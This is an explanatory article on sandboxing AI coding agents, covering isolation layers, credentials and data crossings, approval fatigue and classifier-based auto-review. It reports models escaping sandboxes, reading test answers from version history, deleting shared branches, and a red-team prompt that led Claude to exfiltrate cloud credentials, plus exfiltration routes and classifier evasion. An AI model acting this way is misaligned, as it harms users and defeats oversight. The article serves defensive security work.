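# Sandboxing AI coding agents: isolation and the files, credentials and data that must cross it

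## What is a sandbox for a coding agent, and what has to pass through it?

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and use the network to do software work. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. A sandbox is an environment that enforces limits on what the code running inside it can read, change and contact. Browsers have long run web pages in sandboxes, and cloud companies do the same with their customers' programs. More recently, developers have begun to put coding agents in them too.

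A coding agent in a completely sealed sandbox would be safe but of little use. It needs the project's files, software packages from the internet, a way to return its work, and often credentials, which are the keys and tokens that prove to a service who is making a request. Anything that passes between the sandbox and the outside is a crossing. Even with strong isolation, a sandbox protects its user only as well as its crossings allow.

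### What the agent does on a machine

The model usually runs on its provider's servers. An ordinary program on the developer's computer sends it the user's request and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running shell commands. The model returns the name of a tool and the arguments for it. The program runs that tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back, and this loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop step by step. The loop matters for security because whatever the agent reads becomes part of the model's input, where it can influence the next command.

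Those commands normally run with all of the user's access. Desktop operating systems grant most permissions by user account, so a program that a developer starts from a terminal can open nearly anything the developer can. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a guide for the university's engineers, lists what is accessible on a working developer's machine, including cloud credentials, SSH keys (which log a user in to other machines), tokens for the code-hosting service GitLab, and access to infrastructure that can affect live systems. Many agents ask before they run a risky command, but the prompt only lets the user review that one action and doesn't reduce what the agent can access.

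Companies give agents this access because agents need it to be useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) described the risk they take in return in terms of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do (the blast radius). Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the blast radius grows as people give agents more to work with. A year earlier, the company's engineers would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by May 2026 such access was routine. A sandbox limits the damage a failure can do and has little effect on how likely the failure is.

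### Users, models and attackers

Anthropic sorts the dangers by where they start. Some start with the user, who may be malicious or just careless. A careless user might run a destructive command without understanding it, or tell the agent to bypass a check that has become annoying.

Others start when the model takes a harmful action that nobody requested. Weaker models tend to misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger ones make fewer errors but are better at getting around restrictions. Claude models have broken out of a sandbox to finish a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, also reports that, in outside testing, the model exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity.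 Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also found the model working around broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, always, as far as the company could tell, to complete the user's task.

The remaining dangers come from outside attackers. They can attack the software around the model by conventional means or use prompt injection, which is text that steers an agent into following an attacker's instructions. Attackers put this text where the agent will read it, such as in a project's README file, a bug report, a web page or the output of a command. This works because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same stream, and nothing in that stream enforces a difference between instructions and data. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing in all four agents they tested, which were general-purpose assistants rather than coding tools.

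Models have become much better at ignoring such text. The security company Gray Swan runs benchmarks that measure how often attacks succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports success rates on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark of roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts.

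Newer figures are lower still. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% after 15. In coding scenarios the rate after 15 attempts was 0.3%. The most resistant model from any other company had a rate of 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

These numbers come from a different Gray Swan benchmark, so they can't be compared with those for Opus 4.7. They also depend heavily on which attacks are included. For example, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, but the same model scored 4.8% in the September card, for which Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Attackers tailor their text to the model they are attacking,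 so Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors weren't targeting. Attacks written for Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more often than the reported 1.0%. On the other hand, the tests left out Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, which should lower the rate.

A sandbox is still necessary even when the model reliably refuses attacks. The Decoder reported a success rate of zero for attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but a benchmark covers only attacks that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the common robustness tests as saturated by the company's latest models, which is why OpenAI trained a model to invent new attacks. Even a low success rate matters, because an attacker can plant one poisoned file where thousands of agents will read it. At 0.1% per reading, ten thousand readings would give about ten successes.

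Now that the rates are this low, the better reason for sandboxing is that resistance to injected text doesn't prevent harm from other sources. In February 2026, a researcher on an internal security exercise at Anthropic emailed an employee and persuaded them to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defenses are meant to catch departures from what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instruction, so there was nothing unusual to catch. Limits on which files the agent could open, or which addresses it could contact, would have stopped the theft regardless of who gave the instruction.

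### One boundary toward the host, one toward the network

Those two limits correspond to the two sides of a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes an open-source sandbox for macOS, calls them the south and north boundaries.

The south boundary is between the sandbox and the host, the computer on which the sandbox runs. It works in one direction, protecting the host's running programs and the files the user has not shared from threats inside the sandbox. SideKernel shares the developer's current folder with the sandbox, and Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in it.

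The north boundary separates the sandbox from every other machine, on the local network or the internet. It is meant to stop data in the sandbox from being sent out, and to stop a hostile agent from using the sandbox to attack those machines. Poisoned text and malicious packages also come in through this boundary.

For both boundaries, Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary and assumes it fully controls everything inside the sandbox. The cause of a harmful command doesn't matter, because the sandbox limits commands whether they result from an injected instruction, a model's mistake or a foolish user request. This only works if the agent cannot reach whatever enforces the limits. In the four assistants that Pirch and colleagues examined, the file access checks ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who gained control of one had a good chance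 of controlling the other. Sandboxes avoid this by leaving enforcement to the operating system or a virtual machine, which differ in strength.

A sandbox that restricts only file access or only network access fails quickly. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduces sandboxing in Claude Code, describes both failures. If only file access is restricted, the agent can send any file it can still read anywhere, and it can download malware and run it. A strict file limit reduces the loss, but the agent still has to read the project's source code to do its job.

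If a sandbox blocks network access but leaves the file system open, the agent can still leak data such as the user's SSH keys. It can't send the keys itself, but it can change the settings and scripts that many programs load from the user's home folder. Those programs run outside the sandbox with the user's ordinary network access, so a changed file can make one of them send the keys later.

### Confinement and least privilege

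Butler Lampson described a version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a service program written by somebody else and wants to be sure that the program will not pass the data on. Blocking obvious routes, such as files and messages, is not enough, because the program may also affect the machine in ways that another program can observe, for instance by making it run slower or faster in a pattern. Lampson called such routes covert channels. He also described legitimate channels, where the service hides information in something it has to send, such as a bill to its owner.

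The bill is the part of Lampson's note most relevant to coding agents. It can't be eliminated, because the service must be paid, and it looks plausible to whoever reads it. Requests for software packages and proposed code changes are also necessary and look plausible. Lampson also observed that a confined program must not call an unconfined one unless the customer trusts that program. An agent constantly starts other programs, so a limit on the agent has to cover everything it starts. Anthropic writes that Claude Code's sandbox covers the scripts and subprocesses that a command launches.

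A second old idea, the principle of least privilege, is a guide to how much the user should let through. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They valued this principle mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, which is the same as limiting the blast radius.

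The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to most software. A payroll program needs the same few files every month, so an administrator can list them. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so neither it nor its user can predict at the start which folders, packages or web addresses it will need. The user can grant broad permissions in advance, most of which the job will never use, or start with narrow ones and widen them each time the agent gets stuck. For network access, University of Cambridge engineers recommend starting narrow and keeping each project's additions in a file beside the code so that colleagues can review them.

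### A dependency upgrade and its crossings

Suppose a company has a private web application that its staff use to import customer lists from spreadsheets. The library that reads the spreadsheets is a dependency, meaning a package of other people's code that the application relies on. A new version has come out, and a developer asks a coding agent to upgrade to it. One customer's spreadsheet has caused trouble before, so the developer wants the agent to test with that file, which is in the Downloads folder. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), which describes an open-source sandbox that records what leaves it, gives upgrading a dependency and opening a pull request as typical work for an agent.

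The agent needs the spreadsheet and the repository, which is the project's folder of code and its history. It has to download the new version from a package registry, a server that distributes software packages. The application also uses some of the company's private packages, so the agent needs an access token for the registry. When the upgrade is done, the developer wants to look at the application in a browser, so the sandbox must open a preview port, a numbered address where the browser can reach the running application. Finally, the agent needs permission to open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code.

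| Crossing | What could leak | What the agent or an attacker could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Private source code, and any passwords left in it or in its history | The code itself, and scripts or settings that programs on the host later use |
| Customer spreadsheet | Customers' personal data, or everything in Downloads if the developer shares the whole folder | The original file, if the sandbox can write to it |
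| Private package token | The token, and with it the company's private packages | Packages that other teams install, if the token also permits publishing |
| Package registry | Data hidden in requests to the registry | The project's behavior, through a malicious package |
| Preview port | Whatever the developer types into the page | What the developer's browser loads and runs |
| Pull request | Anything the agent includes in the change or its description | The application, and the automatic jobs that run when code arrives |

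Every job also needs a connection from the agent to its model. If the program that runs the loop is inside the sandbox, the sandbox has to allow traffic to the model's provider even when it blocks all other addresses. Prasakis makes this exception in SideKernel's network switch.

Ghosh reduces most of this to three needs: the network, credentials and a way to hand back work. Each can also cause harm. The network that brings packages in can carry data out, an agent that can read a credential can also send it elsewhere, and the work handed back includes file changes that nobody has reviewed yet. In the example, handing back work can have the widest effect, because a pull request can change the instructions for the company's build servers, which may hold more powerful credentials than the developer's laptop.

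The preview port carries some risk, although it looks like the most harmless item in the table. The developer uses a browser on the host to open a page that comes from code the agent wrote or installed. Prasakis lists the risk that a malicious agent will open ports to expose its own services to the host.

Nearly every grant in the table could be narrower. The developer can copy one spreadsheet into the sandbox instead of sharing the whole Downloads folder, or replace the customers' names with invented ones. The company can issue a token that allows reading packages but not publishing them. These steps aren't difficult, but they take time and require someone to think about the job before it starts.

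Checking the rows one at a time also misses the risk of combining them. The spreadsheet is fairly safe in a sandbox with no route out, and a registry request reveals little when the sandbox holds nothing private. But this job needs both the spreadsheet and the registry, so the agent could read the customers' data and send it out in a registry request. It could do this without breaking out of the sandbox, using two crossings that the developer had good reasons to approve.

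## Why do developers work without a sandbox or keep opening it?

A sandbox can limit these crossings only while it is running, and many developers don't run one. Those who do will eventually give the agent a task that the sandbox blocks, and the quickest fix is often to let the agent past it.

### How many developers use a sandbox

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis ran an online survey, recruiting people through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and forums and Slack channels at Georgia Tech. Eighty people answered, and 68 of them used coding agents. Of these agent users, 26 (38%) were using an isolation environment for their agents, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one.

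The 35 could each give more than one reason. Twenty-one had never considered a sandbox, 11 didn't know of any good options, 9 thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort, and 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Lack of awareness seems to have kept more of them away than any bad experience. By contrast, 6 of the 7 who had stopped using a sandbox said the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

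Another 7 of the 35 answered that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, so the headline figure for people who had "never" used a sandbox may include some who work in one every day. Codex, which 26 of the 68 used, turns its sandbox on by default. Claude Code, which 59 used, leaves its sandbox off until the user enables it, so some of those 7 may have been relying on a sandbox that wasn't on.

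The survey can't show how common sandboxes are among developers in general. The sample of 68 people wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points around the 38%. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects real adoption to be much lower and treats the results as anecdotal. The survey is better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are, but most of the answers came from a list that Prasakis wrote, so a problem missing from the list was less likely to be reported.

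A larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough comparison. Of the 203 developers surveyed, all of whom use coding agents, 53% said they restricted their agents' access, which could mean anything from blocking one folder to using a separate virtual machine. These developers were also volunteers, and they were describing their own habits. Still, in both surveys a large share of active users reported no such limit.

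### What makes sandboxes inconvenient

Prasakis asked the 33 current and former sandbox users what had caused them trouble. Eight named ports and networking, eight named having to set up their tools, settings and logins from scratch, and seven said sharing files with the host was hard or slow. Fewer mentioned installation (5), managing several sandboxes (5) and slowness (4). These numbers are too small to rank the top three. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

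The separation that makes a sandbox useful also causes these complaints, because the developer's tools, logins and settings are on the host. For example, Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product that 12 of the 26 current users had chosen, ignores the agent settings in the user's home folder and loads only those in the project, according to Docker. SideKernel copies the user's Claude plugins and other additions in automatically, which saves work but also brings more of the host into the sandbox. Most such conveniences add a crossing between the host and the sandbox or widen an existing one.

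Some tools don't work in a sandbox at all. Anthropic warns that the container program Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and suggests a setting that makes Docker commands run outside it. In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, a post on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, one user wanted to skip the sandbox because so many things failed there and wasted time. This is a single complaint, but such failures are a common reason for developers to give up a sandbox they had already accepted.

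Prasakis turned the three main complaints into 23 tests: nine on file sharing, five on networking and nine on setup. A product passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19. Three other microVM sandboxes (Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM) each passed 12.

Prasakis built one of the two winners, and also chose and ran the tests. Fixing the pass criteria in advance reduced the room for favoritism in scoring, but not in the choice of tests. SideKernel was the only product to pass the two clipboard tests, one of which was pasting an image into a Claude session. Every test counts equally, so pasting an image counts as much as having an egress allowlist, the list of outside addresses that a sandbox may contact. Docker Sandboxes has an allowlist but SideKernel doesn't, so SideKernel's users must either open the network completely or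 block everything except the connection to Claude, a serious limitation that the equal scores don't reflect.

The tests also measure features, not ease of use. For example, Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM can all make a port available to the host, but only if the user names the port before starting the sandbox. Prasakis recorded such difficulties in separate notes that didn't affect the scores. Testing usability would require watching other developers do real work in each product.

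### Approval prompts and fatigue

Many developers use approval prompts instead of a sandbox or alongside one. Claude Code originally read files freely but asked the user before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. This approval fatigue, as the company calls it, appeared within weeks of the launch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate had reached 97%.

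Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. The same article reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object to some kinds of request. It also describes a direct test of attention. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

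The testers were not working on their own machines or projects, so they had less to lose than developers at work would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with an automated check. Developers at work may well do better than 13.6%. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline within a session, because they were equally low at the start and at the end.

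Carefully reviewing an agent's code doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. By type of action, the share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%. It was highest, at 36%, for access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, all of which can let data out.

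Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and see more prompts. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't use more safeguards.

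A sandbox reduces the number of prompts because commands that stay within its fixed limits don't need separate approval. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts mostly concern something crossing the sandbox boundary, where the decision matters more, but the figure doesn't measure whether people judged those prompts any better.

In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. That suits a job where the main danger is bad code, because the developer can stop the agent and undo its changes, but it doesn't help once a credential has left the machine. Developers seem to interrupt mostly to correct the agent's work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was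 about to run a risky command.

Tired users also create permanent exceptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter gives the agent almost as much freedom as allowing every command, because a Python program can delete files, read credentials or start other programs. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

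Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

Such rules turn past approvals into a lasting policy. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants decided whether to let an agent act based on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Approving a command in a throwaway test environment therefore doesn't mean a developer would approve it on a machine that holds customer data, and a long run of approvals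 may simply be the result of fatigue.

### Letting a model approve

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by giving most of the approvals to a second model. In Claude Code this is called auto mode, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design from March 2026. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. A classifier model decides whether to allow or block each shell command, web request and change outside the project. It first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

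The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool output, where an attacker's text is most likely to appear. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

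Anthropic's figure of roughly 83% of actions caught comes from a test on 52 real cases of overeager behavior, in which the agent tried to help but exceeded what the user had authorized. In one such incident, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it deleted branches on the shared server. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 cases, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

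The 17% is a share of the dangerous actions an agent attempts, not of everything it does. Such attempts are rare, but they add up over long sessions and many users. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be about an even chance that at least one of four would succeed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Better detection of destructive commands won't fix these errors, because they come from misinterpreting what the user meant.

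Auto mode is clearly safer than running with no checks, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment with paid testers suggests that few people are that careful. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers caught only 6 of the commands it missed, and the other 110 got past both.

Auto mode does much worse when the user's request is vague. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as canceling a job or restarting a service without saying which one. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, or 81%. The published rates imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the classifier, probably because the agent made them as edits to project files. The test used an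 early version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project and about where data is going. Still, people often give vague instructions, and the 83% figure doesn't apply to those.

With OpenAI's Auto-review, Codex can act without approval inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only its requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found another way forward in 4 of the denied cases and stopped to wait for a person in the other 3. Manual approval would have caused 720 interruptions.

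In tests on synthetic cases, Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. That can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 83%, because the cases were different. Whether there is a sandbox matters more than the difference between the two numbers. Codex's reviewer rules only on actions that would reach outside the sandbox, so it can make mistakes only about those, and everything else stays under fixed limits. In Claude Code, a user can run auto mode without the sandbox, and then any command the classifier wrongly allows runs with all of the user's access.

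Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Their own testers misled it into approving commands, and a model that was hiding its intentions could write a request that looked harmless. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, objected to auto mode on similar grounds. He preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically, so the same action always gets the same decision. He pointed out that auto mode's default rules let an agent install the packages a project lists, so they would not stop a malicious new version of one. A sandbox might let that version through too, but it could limit what the package reached once it ran.

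### What the products do by default

Most people keep the settings they are given, so the defaults probably matter more than the options. The main coding agents now have quite different defaults.

| Product | A new session on the user's computer | When the sandbox blocks a command | How the user can remove the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode on most individual and team plans; the sandbox is off until the user enables it | Claude may retry the command outside the sandbox, with permission | A mode that bypasses permission checks |
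| Codex | Sandbox on, with changes limited to the workspace and no network for commands | Codex asks the user before going further | Full access, with no sandbox and no prompts |
| Cursor | Sandbox for shell commands where possible, and a classifier for most other actions | The agent can rerun the command outside the sandbox after the classifier reviews it | "Run Everything" |

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, but it was still optional for Enterprise customers at that point. The sandbox is a separate feature. According to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, if the sandbox can't start, for instance because a required program is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. A user who misses the warning may believe the sandbox's limits are in force.

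Codex has the most restrictive default of the three. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox in which Codex needs the user's approval for network access or edits outside the workspace. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions, still recommended this mode for most tasks. Desktop app users had to enable automatic review and full access in the settings before selecting them.

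Cursor has recommended its own version of Auto-review as the default since May 2026. The sandbox blocks network access except to a built-in list of sites that developers commonly need and any sites the user adds. Cursor's *Run Modes* also shows that the agent can read files outside the workspace without asking, unless the user or an administrator chooses the stricter setting that Cursor added in October.

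Google's Gemini CLI also has its own sandbox, and Docker's *YOLO Mode* lists the option that makes the CLI approve every action automatically. "YOLO mode" is the community's nickname for running an agent this way. This is reasonable when a strong sandbox surrounds the agent, and Docker runs Cursor this way by default inside Docker Sandboxes. On an unprotected host, the same option gives the agent access to everything the user can reach.

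### Who can grant an exception

A usable sandbox needs a way to handle jobs that its limits weren't designed for. The simplest is to prompt the user during the session. The user has the context and can answer in seconds, but the agent chooses when to ask and what command to propose. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the limits for each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's approval can lead this program to run a command unsandboxed.

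Developers often give a command much more access than it needs. For example, if a command fails because it can't reach one web address, the user might let Claude Code rerun it outside the sandbox, which gives the command the user's full access to files and the network. Adding the address to the allowlist would grant less access, but the permission would also apply to later commands.

A classifier can make the same decision without getting tired, and in the experiment with paid testers its block rate stayed flat however long the session ran. But it can be wrong, and the agent can respond to a refusal by trying a variation. Cursor's classifier can open files on the user's machine, for example to see what a script does before the agent runs it. That helps it judge the command, but an attacker may have written the file. In its forum post *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor tells users to treat the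 feature as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

An administrator can instead set a rule that neither the agent nor the user can override. Claude Code's settings let a company forbid rerunning commands outside the sandbox, keep Claude Code from starting when the sandbox isn't available, and block every web address the company hasn't approved. Anthropic went further in the first version of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, in which no part of the system could grant an exception. Anthropic reasoned that office workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands.

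A fixed rule can also decide when a person must approve an agent's action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that lets agents edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. Writing anywhere else in the home folder always needs approval, because it could change the agent's own permission settings.

Rules are difficult because someone has to write them before the need arises. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own policies stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decisions to a model. Professional administrators might write better rules, but if those rules are too strict, developers who can't get an exception may move the work to a tool without a sandbox.

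In SideKernel, an agent inside the microVM can ask for extra files or for the network to be turned back on, but the user has to approve the request on the host Mac. This prevents the agent from approving its own requests, though it could still wear the user down by asking repeatedly.

With Docker Sandboxes, the user copies in an extra file by typing a command on the host, so the agent can't trigger an approval window. Prasakis counts this as friction because the user has to open another terminal and remember the sandbox's name. The extra work seems worthwhile for a file the agent needs once a week, since it leaves the user to initiate the copying, but if the agent needed something every few minutes, people would soon share the whole folder instead.

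## How much protection does stronger isolation add?

Some sandboxes enforce their limits with rules in the computer's own operating system, while others run the agent in a virtual machine or on a remote server. Stronger isolation leaves the agent fewer ways to break out, but it doesn't change what the agent can do with anything the developer gave it on purpose, such as a shared folder or an access token.

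### What has to fail for code to escape

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program can open a file, start another program or use the network only through a request to the kernel, called a system call. The kinds of isolation differ in what separates the agent's system calls from the host's kernel.

In the lightest kind of isolation, the host's kernel refuses certain requests from the agent. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS, which checks a program's requests against a list of rules, and bubblewrap on Linux, which gives the program a private view of the file system. Landlock, a newer Linux feature, lets a program without administrator rights give up access to files and network ports for itself and everything it starts. In all three cases, the agent still sends requests directly to the host's kernel, so a serious flaw in that kernel can let it escape.

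A mistake in the product that applies the rules can have the same result. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), a record in a public database of software flaws, describes an escape from Claude Code's sandbox. Versions before 2.1.163 mishandled Git worktrees, which are extra working copies of a project, and this let sandboxed code run commands outside the sandbox. The fault was in Claude Code itself, not in Seatbelt or bubblewrap.

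*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source Linux sandbox that takes the lightweight approach unusually far. Landlock enforces the fixed rules, such as which folders the agent can read, and another kernel feature, seccomp, blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. When a decision depends on details that appear only while a program runs, such as the address it wants to contact, the kernel pauses the call and hands it to a supervisor outside the sandbox. A hostile program could show the supervisor a permitted address and swap in another before the kernel acts, so the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. Wang and Zheng don't claim to protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM when hostile customers share one machine.

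A container gives a program its own files and a separate view of the computer's processes and network. But all the containers on a Linux computer share its kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all, as Ghosh points out. Careless settings can also undo a container's isolation, even if the kernel has no flaw. Agents often need to build and start containers themselves, and the easy way to allow this is to connect them to the host's own Docker service. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that this would give the agent full access to the user's environment. Docker Sandboxes avoids the problem by running a separate Docker service inside each sandbox.

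gVisor puts another kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own to the host. Code that wants to escape generally has to break gVisor first and then find a way past the host's kernel. The extra layer slows system calls down, and some build tools depend on details of Linux that gVisor doesn't reproduce exactly.

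A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor and a program called a hypervisor isolate it from the host. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent can act as administrator inside the microVM. Even if it took over the microVM's kernel, it would still have to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, or in the host programs that provide the microVM's disks, network and shared folders, to get out. Firecracker, the microVM software that Ghosh uses, offers only a few simple virtual devices, so there is less code to attack.

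The agent can also work on a remote machine, where an escape endangers the provider and its other customers instead of the developer's computer. The provider still has to choose one of the kinds of isolation above, and the developer still has to send the project, and often credentials, to the remote machine.

### What stronger isolation costs

Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command on a Linux workstation. It took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, roughly 5 more than without a sandbox. Starting a Docker container for the same command took about 44 times as long, around a quarter of a second. Their paper also lists approximate startup times that weren't part of the test: 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor. Ghosh puts Firecracker's startup in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

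These differences in startup time matter only if the sandbox starts often. Wang and Zheng assume a new sandbox for every command, and an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting Docker containers would take about 8 seconds of every minute. Docker Sandboxes reuses one microVM for many commands, so the user waits for it to start only once.

Wang and Zheng measured running speed with Redis, a database program. Redis ran as fast in Sandlock as with no sandbox, within measurement error, while in Docker it handled about 76% as many requests per second. Sandlock was slower on network messages that its supervisor had to handle. A short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is negligible beside a language model call that takes at least a tenth of a second.

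Wang and Zheng built Sandlock and chose the tests. A database test is also a poor guide to how fast code compiles or test suites run in Sandlock. Wang and Zheng successfully ran common tools such as Python, make and Node in it but didn't report the tools' speed. Slowdown may not be the main drawback of isolation, since few of the sandbox users in Prasakis's survey complained about it.

### Three designs from Anthropic

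Anthropic has used three kinds of isolation in its own products. The table describes Claude Code with its sandbox turned on, and Cowork as it was first released.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | In a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing on the user's computer | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files |
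| Claude Code | On the user's computer, under Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Files on the computer for reading, only the workspace for writing, and no network by default | The user has to judge commands that need more access |
| Claude Cowork | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder | A whole virtual machine has to start, and the agent depended on it |

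On claude.ai, isolation mainly protects Anthropic's own systems and separates customers from each other. For the two products that run on the user's computer, Anthropic matched the isolation to the user's ability to supervise. Developers can usually judge a shell command, so Claude Code has a lighter sandbox and asks the user about exceptions. Cowork, which is for office workers, uses a virtual machine and allows no exceptions. The distinction is sensible, although Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that few people read such commands carefully.

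In Cowork's first design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the loop that sends requests to the model and acts on its replies. If the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and Claude couldn't help the user find the cause. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine crashes, Claude can't run code in it, but it can still talk to the user and help fix the problem.

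Anthropic says this change had minimal impact on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses that the agent's code can reach. That is true only of code that runs in the virtual machine. A program on the host now acts on the model's replies, so the protection depends on that program sending all code to the virtual machine.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. These programs offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. They were harder to audit inside the virtual machine and broke when it changed, and some needed to work with databases or other programs on the host. They now run like any other software the user has installed, so the virtual machine doesn't limit what they can do. Both changes made Cowork more useful by running more of it on the host.

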